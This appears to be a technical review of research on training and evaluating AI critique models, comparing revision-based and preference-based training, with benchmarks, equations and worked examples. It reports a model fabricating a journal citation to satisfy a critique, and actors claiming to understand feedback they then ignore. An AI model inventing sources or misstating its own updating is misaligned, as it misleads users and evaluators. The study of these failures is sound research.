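In the language tasks, how much a better-rated critique improved the revision depended on the actor. Llama 2's revisions improved by almost the same amount with each step up in critique rating, 0.78 and then 0.79, while InternLM2's improved by only 0.09 at the first step and by 1.68 at the second. The revision ratings may also make the reference critiques look more useful than they are. GPT-4 drafted each reference critique and then a reference revision, which later served as the standard for judging revised answers, so an actor that followed the critique would tend to produce something close to that standard.

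GPT-4's ratings of critiques also depended heavily on the references. In a separate check, their correlation with human ratings was 0.66 with a reference critique and 0.47 without one. In one case, a user asked for a recipe for koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk soup, and the answer was a repetitive list of chopped vegetables. The critique said only that the recipe was missing. GPT-4 rated this critique 8 without a reference and 2 with a detailed one. The lower rating makes sense for a reader who wants to know everything that's wrong with the answer, but it could be a poor guide to the critique's utility, because an actor that can already produce the recipe might need only that one sentence.

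Lan and colleagues also tested revision without critiques. Averaged over the models they evaluated, 14.4% of revised answers in mathematics and programming were correct with no critique, 13.0% with the actor's own critique, and 43.7% with the reference critique. In the language tasks, the models' own critiques raised the average rating slightly, from 5.16 to 5.48. As in OpenAI's 2022 experiments, an ordinary critique helped little more than an instruction to improve the answer, and sometimes less.

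### Which faults in a critique do the most damage

A single rating can't show why one critique works better than another. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), Cen, Li and colleagues studied this by damaging good human critiques in one respect at a time.

The critiques came from a project to write detailed video captions. A model drafted a caption, a trained annotator wrote a critique, and a model used the critique to revise the caption. If the new caption still contained errors, the annotator changed the critique and tried again. Because the critiques had to lead to correct captions, annotators were encouraged to make them accurate, complete and constructive. A constructive critique identifies each fault and explains how to fix it.

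Suppose a critique says that a man in the video is wearing black, not white. A language model might make it inaccurate by changing "black" to "blue" or inserting a false point elsewhere. It could make the critique incomplete by deleting a correction, or unconstructive by keeping the complaint that the man isn't wearing white but leaving out the right colour.

Cen and colleagues then trained a video model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on each version of the data and tested how well it wrote captions, told a revised caption from its flawed draft, and wrote critiques. They scored captions and critiques with BLEU-4, which measures how much a text overlaps with a reference in runs of up to four words. They scored the second task by the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

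| Critiques used in training | Writing captions | Telling captions apart | Writing critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, after a second quality check | 18.2 | 89.8 | 41.7 |
| Human, before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1 | 35.7 |
| Unconstructive | 13.4 | 67.2 | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6 | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1 | 21.9 |

Accuracy mattered most on all three tasks. It mattered slightly more than completeness for writing captions and substantially more for the other two tasks. A model trained on inaccurate critiques did slightly worse than chance at telling captions apart. Training on captions without critiques or labels for good and bad captions produced a caption score of 12.0. Inaccurate critiques therefore removed almost all the benefit of the extra training data for caption writing.

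The three kinds of damage changed the critiques by different amounts. Making a critique inaccurate usually meant changing or adding one point, whereas making it unconstructive removed the fix from every point. Accuracy came out as the most important property even though the procedure changed it relatively little. Some of the harm attributed to incompleteness came from inaccuracy, because when a critique made only one point, the deletion procedure replaced it with a false statement that the caption was accurate and needed no edits.

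These scores measure a model after training on thousands of critiques, so they don't show how much one false point would harm a single revision. An actor that can see the video might notice the mistake and ignore it.

Cen and colleagues also examined the critiques that OpenAI released with its 2022 study. They estimated that at least 47% of the critiques of summaries and 49% of the critiques of answers to questions suggested no fix. One was just a request for more description of a story's main character. This could help explain why an unselected critique did no better than direct refinement, since OpenAI's model was trained on human critiques of this kind.

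But the estimate counts a critique as unconstructive if an editor would need to consult the source text to act on it. One critique said that a summary of global reactions to a speech should include the African Union's response, without saying what the response was. OpenAI's model had the article when it revised the summary, so it could have found the response there. Whether a critique is constructive depends partly on what the reviser has access to.

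### Scoring critics by the corrected solution

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores critic models on their corrected solutions rather than on their critiques. Each model receives a question and someone else's solution, then writes a step-by-step critique followed by a corrected solution. Its score is the percentage of corrected solutions that reach the right final answer. The questions come from eight collections, mostly in mathematics and science, and about half of the initial solutions are already right.

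Tang and colleagues designed this test because CriticBench, an earlier benchmark, counts a critique as good if it correctly labels the solution right or wrong. They had graduate students in science and mathematics check critiques of solutions to competition problems. About 81% of the critiques gave the correct label, but roughly a third of those were poor. Some called a wrong solution wrong without finding its real error, much as the proof verifiers in Kong and colleagues' tests did. Others called a right solution right but claimed that one of its steps was faulty.

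The students also classed 14.6% of all critiques as good despite an incorrect label, but that figure means little. They were told to mark down a critique with the wrong label only if its reasoning contradicted the label. A critique that confidently approved every step of a wrong solution could therefore pass as good.

The table compares how well six models solved the problems themselves with how well they corrected other models' solutions. Three of the models also took a separate test in which every initial solution was wrong.

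| Model | Solving alone | Correcting, half already right | Correcting, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 65.6 | not tested |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 61.0 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 58.7 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 57.2 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0 | 55.8 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 55.1 | not tested |

Tang and colleagues don't also rank these models by critique ratings, and the models that Lan and colleagues rated are from an older generation, so the results can't show whether judging by corrected solutions would change the ranking. They do show that the best solver isn't necessarily the best critic, since Qwen2.5-72B-Math solved the most problems but came third at correcting solutions, behind o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering.

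The ranking of the critics also changes with the share of initial solutions that are already right. Qwen2.5-72B-Math beat Llama 3.1 when half of them were right and lost to it when all were wrong, with the general-purpose Qwen model in between both times. The gaps are only a few points and the two tests used different solutions, but such a reversal is plausible. A critic that recognises right solutions and leaves them alone has an advantage in the first test but not in the second, where every solution needs repair.

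The models had difficulty leaving correct solutions alone. A critic that never changed anything would score about 50 in the mixed test, and GPT-4o averaged only five points more. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all six models scored below 50, so their changes did more harm than good.

In RealCritic, each model writes both the critique and the correction, so the score combines two abilities that don't always go together. In Lan and colleagues' results, GPT-4 rated Claude Instant's critiques higher than GPT-3.5's, at 5.88 against 5.21. But when both models revised mathematics and programming answers using the same reference critiques, GPT-3.5 got 64% right and Claude Instant got 50%. A test like RealCritic could therefore rank the better reviser first even if the other model wrote better critiques.

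A model might also solve the problem afresh without using its own critique. Tang and colleagues checked 100 outputs for this shortcut and found that 98 followed the required process of critique, then correction. This suggests that the model usually did the steps in order, but a model can write a critique and then a correct solution even if the critique didn't help.

### Why large differences are easier to judge

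Large differences in critique quality carry over to revisions. A reference critique written with access to the solution helps far more than one from a weak model, and an intact critique makes better training data than a damaged one. Training a critic on critique preferences usually involves comparing critiques that are much closer in quality, because the same model writes both and neither may be obviously bad.

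A judge who reliably separates good critics from bad ones can still be unreliable when two critiques are close in quality. Suppose each rating equals the critique's true usefulness plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one point. The judge would then rank two critiques correctly 98% of the time if they are really three points apart, but only 58% of the time if they are 0.3 points apart. DPO gives both labels the same weight, so a dataset full of close pairs could be very noisy even with such a judge.

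A consistent preference for thorough critiques also affects judgments most when the critiques are otherwise close in quality. It rarely changes the verdict between a useful critique and a hopeless one, so tests that compare critiques of very different quality are unlikely to reveal it.

Two of the results come closer to the comparisons that matter in training, which are between critiques of similar quality. OpenAI's 2022 experiment selected among critiques that one model had written about the same answer. It found a benefit, but the result was noisy and the actor was its own judge. In the captioning study, the second quality check improved critiques that were already decent, raising the caption score from 14.8 to 18.2. However, the reviewers were correcting errors they could verify against the video, which is easier than deciding which of two accurate critiques will be more useful. Testing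 that decision directly requires pairs of critiques from the same critic, with one preference between the critiques and a separate one between the resulting revisions.

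## One set of critiques, two training signals

Yu and colleagues came close to running this test. Their critics wrote several critiques of each answer, which the team used to build two kinds of training data. In refinement-oriented critique optimization (RCO), each critique's score is based on the revisions that follow it. In direct preferences of critique optimization (DPCO), a judge reads two critiques and picks one. Both methods started from the same critic models and used the same judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, so the main difference in how the critics were trained is whether the judge evaluated revisions or critiques. Other differences between the methods limit what the results can prove.

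### Forty verdicts on every answer

The training material began with 10,000 prompts covering dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and programming. Four of Meta's Llama chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered every prompt, giving 40,000 initial answers. RCO used 8,000 of these answers for each critic. The critic wrote four critiques of each answer, and the model that had written the answer revised it five times for each critique. Qwen judged each revision twice, as described earlier, for a total of 40 verdicts per answer and 320,000 per critic.

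A critique's estimated utility is the average of its ten verdicts, so seven wins, one tie and two losses give 0.75.

DPCO requires no revisions. Qwen compared the first critique of an answer with the second, and the third with the fourth. Since this takes far fewer verdicts per answer, Yu and colleagues gave DPCO five times as much material. They kept 56,535 pairs per critic after dropping invalid and inconsistent verdicts. Two pairs from each of the 40,000 answers would make 80,000, so Qwen apparently gave no usable verdict on about three pairs in ten. When a judge finds little difference between two critiques, its verdict may depend on the order in which they appear.

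### How RCO turns utility into a target

RCO looks for a critic whose critiques have high utility on average, with a penalty for moving too far from the original critic. A constant, β, sets the weight of the penalty. This kind of problem has a known solution. If p(c) is the probability that the original critic writes critique c, the ideal critic writes it with probability

p*(c) = p(c) × e^(U(c)/β) / Z

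Useful critiques become more probable and useless ones less so, and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the change that each critique should undergo:

log [p*(c) / p(c)] = U(c)/β − log Z

The loss measures how far the critic in training, p_θ, is from that change. For one answer with N critiques it is

(1/2N) × Σ ( log [p_θ(cᵢ) / p(cᵢ)] + log Z − U(cᵢ)/β )²

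The first term inside the brackets is the change in the critique's probability so far, and the other two terms subtract the desired change. Squaring the difference penalises both overshooting and undershooting. Σ adds up the squares for the N critiques (four here), and the fraction in front averages them and halves the average.

Nobody can compute Z exactly, because it covers every critique that the critic could possibly write. Yu and colleagues estimate it by averaging e^(U/β) over the four critiques they have. With β at 0.1, the value they used, four invented critiques would get these targets:

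| Critique | Utility | Desired probability, relative to the original critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 0.8 | unchanged |
| 3 | 0.6 | one seventh |
| 4 | 0.5 | one twentieth |

Answers revised using the second critique beat the initial answer 80% of the time, yet the loss leaves that critique's probability unchanged because the same set contains a better one. If the other three critiques all had a utility of 0.5, the target for this one would be almost 3.5 times its original probability. If all four had the same utility, whether 0.9 or 0.5, none of their probabilities would change. So although RCO measures each critique's utility against the initial answer, it trains on the differences in utility between critiques of that answer.

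DPO, which Yu and colleagues used for DPCO, would treat a win for critique 1 over critique 2 the same as a win over critique 4. RCO's target is to multiply the probability ratio between critiques 1 and 2 by 2.7, and the ratio between critiques 1 and 4 by 55.

That sensitivity is also a drawback, because the estimates of utility are noisy. An error of 0.24 in the gap between two critiques' estimated utilities, the standard deviation in the seasons example with the weak actor, would change the desired ratio of their probabilities by a factor of 11.

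Yu and colleagues took the squared-error loss from Direct Reward Optimisation, a method designed for data such as a single response with a thumbs up or down (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024, *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*). Because there is only one response per prompt, the method trains a separate model to estimate the quantity that plays the role of log Z. Richemond and colleagues also prove a limit on how far errors in this estimate can push the trained model from the ideal one. The limit loosens as the penalty constant β shrinks, so estimating log Z from only four critiques is a real weakness when β is 0.1.

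### What GPT-4 made of the revisions

For the main test, Yu and colleagues used 2,500 new prompts and added a fifth actor, Llama 3 70B. Each actor revised its answer once per critique, and GPT-4 compared each revision with the initial answer. The table shows the average utility of all five critics on a scale from 0 to 100. Auto-J and UltraCM are open models already trained to write critiques.

| Critic | Before training | After DPCO | After RCO |
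|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J 13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM 13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

The actors scored 72.6 when they revised without a critique. After DPCO, which trains on critique preferences, the scores with all five critics were within two points of that. The training had raised the scores for the weakest critics to roughly the no-critique level and lowered the best critic's score towards it. Only RCO produced critiques that clearly helped the actors do better than they did without one.

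Llama 3 8B's losses under DPCO came from dialogue, where its utility fell from 75.8 to 68.7, and from mathematics and programming. GPT-4 also rated the revised answers one at a time from 1 to 10, and the critic's average was 6.33 before training, 6.07 after DPCO and 6.62 after RCO.

This test favors RCO because it scores critics the same way RCO trains them, by whether a language model prefers the revised answer to the initial one. The judge was Qwen in training and GPT-4 in the test, but a critic could still learn to request changes that both models prefer but that don't make the answers more correct.

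Tests with known solutions are a useful check here. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 42.1% of the actors' initial answers were right. After critiques from Llama 3 8B, 58.1% were right before the critic was trained, 60.8% after DPCO and 71.0% after RCO. On MATH, which has harder competition problems, accuracy after critiques was 25.4% before training, 21.9% after DPCO and 32.3% after RCO, compared with 22.9% when the actors revised without a critique. Both methods improved Llama 2 7B's critiques on GSM8K, raising the actors' accuracy from 48.9% to 55.3% with DPCO and 64.3% with RCO.

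RCO, which trains critics on the revisions their critiques lead to, apparently also made them better at telling good answers from bad ones. On RewardBench, where the critic picks the better of two answers, a task neither method trained for, Llama 3 8B scored 69.7% before training, 65.6% after DPCO and 77.6% after RCO.

### The same critics in front of human raters

Yu and colleagues then asked people for both kinds of preference. They used 200 answers, 40 for each task, and compared critiques from the RCO version of Llama 3 8B with critiques from three other models: the same model before training, its DPCO version, and the much larger Llama 3 70B. Three doctoral students read pairs of critiques and chose the better one or declared a tie. They also compared the two revised answers, all of which came from Llama 2 7B.

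The raters and the model judge were both told to look closely at the suggestions for improvement when comparing critiques, so both had to predict which critique would help.

The next table gives RCO's lead in percentage points, which is the share of answers on which raters preferred RCO minus the share on which they preferred the rival. A negative figure means the rival won.

| Task | Untrained 8B, critiques | Untrained 8B, revisions | DPCO, critiques | DPCO, revisions | Llama 3 70B, critiques | Llama 3 70B, revisions |
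|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 30 | 32.5 | −17.5 | −7.5 | 72.5 | 12.5 |
| Summaries | 45 | 32.5 | 20 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| Question answering | 20 | −5 | −7.5 | 10 | 67.5 | 40 |
| Mathematics | 30 | 40 | 20 | 37.5 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Programming | 30 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 2.5 |
| All tasks | 31 | 22.5 | 8.5 | 20.5 | 50.5 | 19.5 |

RCO won all six overall comparisons, so training the critic on revisions didn't make its critiques less appealing to readers. They beat the untrained model's critiques by 31 points, although no judge compared critiques during training.

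DPCO also made critiques more appealing to readers. RCO's lead in critique preference was 31 points over the untrained critic but only 8.5 over the DPCO critic. Its lead in preference for the revised answers barely changed, from 22.5 points over the untrained critic to 20.5 over the DPCO critic.

The 70B model shows the opposite mismatch. Raters liked its critiques least by a wide margin, yet the revisions based on them came slightly closer to matching RCO's than those of either other rival. With Llama 2 7B as the actor, GPT-4 also scored the 70B model's critiques highest of the three rivals for utility, at 78.9, compared with 72.1 for the untrained 8B model's and 68.5 for the DPCO critic's. The raters' preferences among critiques imply the reverse order.

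That reversal is tentative, because GPT-4 judged revisions of different answers and human raters found the three sets of revisions about equally far behind RCO's. Nobody compared the rivals with each other directly, so their order depends on how each fared against RCO. Using the initial answer as a fixed point of comparison has the same weakness. Still, nothing in the human results suggests that the large deficit of the 70B model's critiques particularly hurt its revisions.

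### Where the raters' preferences came from

Raters also gave a main reason for each preference, choosing from accuracy, thoroughness, clarity and constructiveness. A critique counted as constructive if it offered useful suggestions or detailed steps for the revision.

| Winning critique | Wins | Accuracy | Thoroughness | Clarity | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCO, against DPCO | 76 | 30% | 13% | 16% | 41% |
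| DPCO, against RCO | 59 | 19% | 44% | 17% | 20% |
| RCO, against Llama 3 70B | 132 | 15% | 23% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 3 70B, against RCO | 31 | 42% | 13% | 26% | 19% |

The DPCO critic won mainly because its critiques were thorough, while RCO won against it mainly because its critiques gave the actor instructions. This difference closely matches the one between critiques A and B in the seasons example.

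RCO's wins over the 70B model, by contrast, were most often due to clarity, while the larger model's rare wins were mostly due to accuracy. A badly organised critique is tiresome for a person who has to compare dozens of them. A language model may extract the same advice from it easily, which would explain why RCO's lead shrank from 50.5 points in critique preference to 19.5 in revision preference. This is a guess, since Yu and colleagues didn't test whether rewriting the 70B model's critiques more clearly would change the revisions.

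### How much of the mismatch is noise

Pairs of raters agreed on 63%, 58.5% and 61.5% of the critique comparisons, and on 79.5%, 73.5% and 77% of the revision comparisons. Raters given three options would agree fairly often by chance, so the critique figures are low. Comparing revisions was evidently easier, because raters only had to judge two answers to a question, while comparing critiques also meant judging every claim the critiques made about a third text.

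Disagreement among raters can make the two kinds of preference diverge even when the better critique always leads to the better revision. Suppose, ignoring ties, that each rater independently picks the truly better option with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The average agreement is 61% on critiques, which implies a p of about 0.73, and 77% on revisions, which implies about 0.87. Suppose one rater judges the critiques and another judges the revisions. Even if critique preference and revision preference never really conflicted, the two raters would favour different critics whenever exactly one of them was wrong. The chance of that is 0.73 × 0.13 + 0.27 × 0.87, or 33%, so about a third of the pairs would look like conflicts.

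Combining several raters' labels reduces false conflicts. The reported shares are all consistent with a single verdict per answer, so Yu and colleagues probably merged the three labels somehow. If they took a majority vote, the same assumptions still give false conflicts on 21% of the pairs.

Noise also shrinks the overall leads, because random mistakes give some of the winner's verdicts to the loser. The noisier the judgment, the more the lead shrinks. Under the majority vote, a true lead of 20 points would appear as about 13 points for critiques and 18 for revisions. RCO led DPCO by 8.5 points on critiques and 20.5 on revisions. With only 200 answers sampled, each lead has a standard error of nearly six points, so the gap between them could easily be noise.

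The comparison with the 70B model is harder to dismiss. If noise were the cause, RCO's lead should be smaller in critique preference, where the raters were less reliable, but it was 31 points larger than in revision preference, about four times the standard error of the difference. The actor might be diluting the effect, since a weak model that uses every critique poorly will produce more similar revisions. But dilution would shrink RCO's lead over each rival, leaving its lead over the DPCO critic by far the smallest of the three, and the three revision leads are actually within three points of each other.

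The results for individual tasks are weak evidence. In two of the fifteen comparisons, both in question answering, the raters preferred one critic's critiques but the other's revisions. Against the untrained critic, RCO's critiques won 17 times and lost 9, while its revisions won 15 and lost 17. Against DPCO, its critiques won 13 and lost 16, while its revisions won 19 and lost 15. In both cases, turning two of RCO's losses into wins would remove the reversal. With 40 answers, a lead has a standard error of about 14 points, so neither of RCO's deficits differs clearly from zero.

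The largest differences between tasks are also uncertain. RCO's 52.5-point lead over DPCO on revised code is far larger than sampling error could explain, but it is unclear whether that lead is really larger than the 37.5-point lead in mathematics.

### Advice that the actor could only pretend to follow

An example from Yu and colleagues shows how a plausible suggestion can damage an answer. The question asks what material a steel rocking chair is made of, and the initial answer is that steel is a structural element used to make chairs. The DPCO critic labels this answer unclear, shallow and unsupported, and recommends adding evidence, such as links to reputable sources or citations to academic studies.

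The actor, which had no sources to consult, wrote a longer answer citing a study in the *Journal of Materials Science* as finding that steel suits rocking chairs because it is strong, durable and attractive. Yu and colleagues classify this as a hallucination. The actor followed the advice as well as it could, so the fault lies with the critique, which the actor could not satisfy honestly.

Following the RCO critique of the same answer, the actor's revision states that the chair is made of steel and that the seat or back may be wood, plastic or fabric. It also adds a paragraph on welding and brazing, because the critique included a request for details of how such chairs are made. That is a lot of text for a question whose wording contains the answer. RCO was the better critic here, but it too found faults when the question needed only a one-word answer.

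### Vague advice and precise but wrong advice

The programming example at first seems to clearly favor RCO. The task is to write a function that takes a rotated sorted list, in which some elements have been moved from the end to the front, and returns how many were moved. The correct answers for the three tests are 3, 3 and 0. The initial code instead counts every pair of elements in the wrong order, so it returns 21, 9 and 0 and passes only the third test.

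The DPCO critique correctly explains that the code counts misplaced pairs when it should count rotations. It also objects to the code's speed, variable names and lack of comments. For the repair, it recommends a more accurate approach, "such as the one described in the solution", but doesn't describe any solution. The actor rewrote the loop and added comments. The new code counts the places where an element is larger than the next one, treating the first element as following the last. It returns 1 for all three tests and fails them all, including the one that the initial code passed.

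The RCO critique's diagnosis, that the code compares only adjacent elements, is slightly wrong. But the critique includes instructions to find the position where the order breaks and subtract it from the length of the list. The actor followed them, and the new code returns 7, 3 and 0.

It passes two of the three tests. The recipe is wrong because it subtracts the position where the order breaks from the length of the list, when that position is already the answer. The second test passes only by luck, because its list has six elements and the order breaks at position 3, so the subtraction also gives 3.

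Yu and colleagues rightly present this case as a contrast between vague suggestions and ones that an actor can carry out. It also shows that a revision preference can miss whether the code works. The RCO revision is closer to working code than the initial answer, so a judge who compares the two will probably prefer it, which gives the critique a high utility. But neither version works, and both critiques would score zero under a test suite that gives credit only when all tests pass.

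The example is just as much a problem for critique preferences. A judge who checks the diagnosis would favour the DPCO critique, while one who wants concrete steps would favour the RCO critique and might not notice that the steps are wrong. The raters chose the RCO critique, mainly for its clarity.

### Did the signal make the difference, or the loss function?

The gap between RCO and DPCO could come from the loss function rather than the judgments used in training. RCO trains on graded scores with a squared error, whereas DPCO trains on labels with DPO, and Yu and colleagues credit their loss with making better use of the scores. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) draws the same distinction between methods that learn which response is better and methods that learn how much better it is. If the second kind is stronger, RCO might have outperformed DPCO even if it had been trained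 on critique scores.

DPO can also go wrong by itself. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a toy problem with three responses worth 2, 1 and 0 points. When 50 of the 60 comparisons involved the same pair, DPO left the best response with the lowest probability, 21%, and the average reward fell below its starting value. With ten comparisons for each pair, the average reward rose. This shows that a model can get worse after DPO even when the data reflect the true order of the responses. Llama 3 8B got worse under DPCO, but the toy problem is weak evidence that it did so for this reason, because DPCO compared each pair of critiques only once or not at all, and two of the five critics improved a good deal under the same loss.

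One of Yu and colleagues' experiments suggests that the loss function doesn't fully explain RCO's advantage over DPCO. To see whether they could save money, they reduced the number of critiques per answer and revisions per critique, down to two critiques with one revision each. Performance fell slightly, but RCO still beat DPCO in every configuration. With one revision per critique, most critiques either win or lose, so the utility score can hardly express degrees. RCO therefore kept its advantage with data that looked much more like ordinary preferences.

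The squared error also differs from DPO in other ways. It can learn from ties, and its loss stops falling once a critique reaches its target, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two critiques widens. The training data also differed, with RCO making five passes over 8,000 answers and DPCO making one pass over its larger set. Running DPO twice on the same pairs of critiques, labelled once by critique preference and once by utility, would isolate the effect of the labels, but Yu and colleagues didn't include that experiment.

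### A model's opinion of critiques

DPCO's critique preferences came from Qwen, so its poor results might also reflect how Qwen judges critiques, and may not show how well human preferences would work. CriticGPT's training relied on contractors who had inserted the bug themselves and so knew what a good critique should mention. Qwen had a reference solution for mathematics problems but none for the other tasks.

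Some evidence suggests that models are unreliable in this role. *MAGIC* (2025), which describes a system for grading essays and writing feedback, had people choose between the system's feedback and human feedback on five criteria. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with their choices only slightly, because it favored the machine-written text. However, the sample was only 12 pairs, and this bias could not have affected DPCO, where the same model wrote both critiques in every pair.

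The human evaluation offers a better check on Qwen. RCO's lead in critique preference was 22.5 points smaller against the DPCO critic than against the untrained one, so training on Qwen's preferences made the critiques more attractive to human raters. Those preferences therefore seem roughly similar to those of human readers. The revised answers did not improve along with the critiques, so a judge that agreed more closely with readers might not have helped much.

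Judging revisions turned out to need far less skill. Yu and colleagues trained the RCO version of Llama 3 8B again with other judges in Qwen's place:

| Judge of the revisions | Judge's accuracy on RewardBench | Utility of the trained critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.1% | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6% | 84.7 |
| Llama 3 8B itself | 69.7% | 82.6 |
| PairRM, a small reward model | 54.2% | 77.5 |

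The critic learned almost as much from judging the revisions of its own critiques as it did from a judge nine times its size. It reached 77.5 when PairRM judged the revisions, although PairRM's accuracy is barely above chance, compared with 72.9 when it was trained on Qwen's critique preferences. A poor judge of answers therefore gave a better training signal than a good judge of critiques, though the loss function also differed.

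### Old actors and new ones

The actors in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and the human raters saw revisions from the weakest of them. A stronger actor might depend less on explicit instructions, as in the seasons example, which could narrow RCO's lead.

The results for separate actors don't show the gap closing as actors improve. With Llama 2 7B revising, RCO critics beat their DPCO versions by an average of 4.8 points of utility, and by less than two points for three of the five critics. With Llama 3 70B, the strongest actor, the average gap was 9 points and the smallest was 5.5.

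The benefit of having a critic at all did shrink with the stronger actor. Llama 2 7B scored 58.7 when it revised without a critique and 82.6 with the best RCO critic. Llama 3 70B scored 87.5 without a critique, between 89.1 and 93.6 with RCO critics, and between 80.4 and 84.8 with DPCO critics. When an actor can already improve its answer without help, a critique chosen for its appeal to a reader can make the revision worse.

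Llama 3 70B is far behind current models, and none of these figures separates the effect of the actor's strength from that of the loss function. When Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward using one training algorithm and a newer actor, the difference was much smaller and did not always favour revisions.

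## Correct feedback that the actor does not use

The DPCO critique of the rotated-list code correctly identified the fault but did not include a fix. Even an accurate and specific critique can fail to improve the answer if the actor ignores it or can't carry it out. A judge who sees only the initial and revised answers will then conclude that the critique was useless.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much good feedback language models fail to use. The critics had the correct answers, so most of the mistakes that remained after feedback had to come from the actor.

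### Ten attempts with a well-informed critic

In their experiment, the actor answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a critic writes feedback and the actor tries again, with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in its prompt. This continues until the answer is right or the actor has had ten rounds. Right answers leave the loop, so accuracy can't fall, and the experiment doesn't measure the harm that critiques do to answers that were already right.

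Jiang and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback. The simplest states only that the actor's answer is wrong. For the second, the actor model itself explains what went wrong after seeing the correct answer and, if the dataset has one, a worked solution. For the third and best, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini writes the explanation from the same material. Both explanations are supposed to guide the actor without revealing the final answer, and a filter masks the answer if it appears.

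Better feedback improved the final accuracy of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. With GPT-4.1 mini's explanations instead of the bare verdict, accuracy rose by 26.7 points to 73.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and by 10.6 points to 96.5% on the science questions of GPQA.

The GPQA result with the bare verdict is odd, though. Each question has four options, so an actor that ruled out each rejected option would answer every question correctly by its fourth attempt, but Maverick still missed about 14%. The models often kept choosing the same one or two options, even after repeated feedback that these were wrong.

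### How far the actors fell short

Target accuracy is the accuracy an ideal actor would reach if it used all the correct feedback. It can be below 100%, because a critic who knows the answer may still write misleading feedback. Suppose an actor fails to solve 20 of 100 questions, five of them because of bad feedback. The target is then roughly 95%, which is 15 points above the actor's accuracy of 80%.

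The study tested five actors on nine tasks. The actors were three Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking (a long stretch of reasoning before the answer). Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. The best actors still finished 15 to 25 points below their targets on AIME and 3 to 8 points below on GPQA. Claude with extended thinking started at about 50% on AIME, well ahead of the others, but also levelled off far short of its target.

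Both Claude models became nearly perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers. When the numbers were in base 16, no actor got above 20%, although the feedback supplied the partial products and masked only the final sum. These actors probably couldn't do the arithmetic that the feedback required.

OpenAI's o4-mini classified the errors that remained after the last round. The table shows the percentage it attributed to resistance, meaning the actor failed to use clear and accurate feedback, and the percentage it attributed to faults in the feedback.

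| Task | Resistance, Claude 3.7 | Resistance, with extended thinking | Faulty feedback, Claude 3.7 | Faulty feedback, with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPQA | 100 | 85.7 | 0 | 14.3 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 72.4 | 71.7 | 25.0 | 28.3 |
| MMLU Pro (mixed subjects) | 64.6 | 62.8 | 28.0 | 30.8 |

Some of these percentages describe very few errors. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and 85.7% of the GPQA errors could be six out of seven. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini's labels on 96% of a sample, so the labels are fairly reliable. But o4-mini could also label a problem as too complicated for the model, and the published breakdown doesn't show that label separately, so "resistance" may include errors where the actor tried to follow the feedback and couldn't.

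### What resistance looks like

One problem was to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. Llama 4 Scout answered 1/4, assuming that such points fill a smaller rectangle with sides half as long. According to the feedback, the boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the line from the centre to each corner, which is usually slanted. Scout restated this correctly, wrote that its understanding had changed, and answered 1/4 again. The right answer is 1/2, because each bisector cuts its quarter of the rectangle in half.

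Across all models and tasks, the actor claimed to understand the feedback in more than 95% of replies and expressed willingness to update in more than 96%. An actor's agreement with a critique is therefore poor evidence that it uses the critique.

In another example, Scout was probably right to reject feedback that was labelled correct. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Scout answered wheat and cited Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. The answer key had a different crop, so GPT-4.1 mini told Scout to find the cereal that really came first, without offering any evidence. Scout kept its answer. Jiang and colleagues present this as resistance, but the usual account starts with Borlaug's work on wheat in Mexico in the 1940s.

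Resistance also depends on how explicit the feedback is. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scored answers against checklists averaging ten items and told the actor which items it had failed. After five turns, Claude Opus 4.1 had gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had gained only 28.7 points. This is an easier test than Jiang and colleagues', because the feedback lists the exact requirements on which the judge will score the next answer. A strong actor can evidently use nearly all of its feedback when it is this explicit.

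### Attempted remedies and possible causes

Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies on the Llama 4 models. Raising the sampling temperature made the answers more varied but hardly any more accurate. Results improved more when they also drew 25 answers in each round and discarded any that the actor had already given, but accuracy still fell short of the target. This filter uses only the fact that the earlier answers were wrong, so the gain may come from a wider search rather than better use of the feedback.

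They also looked for causes, and rejected several:

- Familiarity. Llama 3.3's accuracy on factual questions, before or after feedback, showed no consistent relation to how often people viewed the relevant Wikipedia pages.
- Complexity. Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on the five-digit version.
- A core of impossible questions. At least one of the three Llama models failed on 29 GPQA questions, but all three failed on only two.

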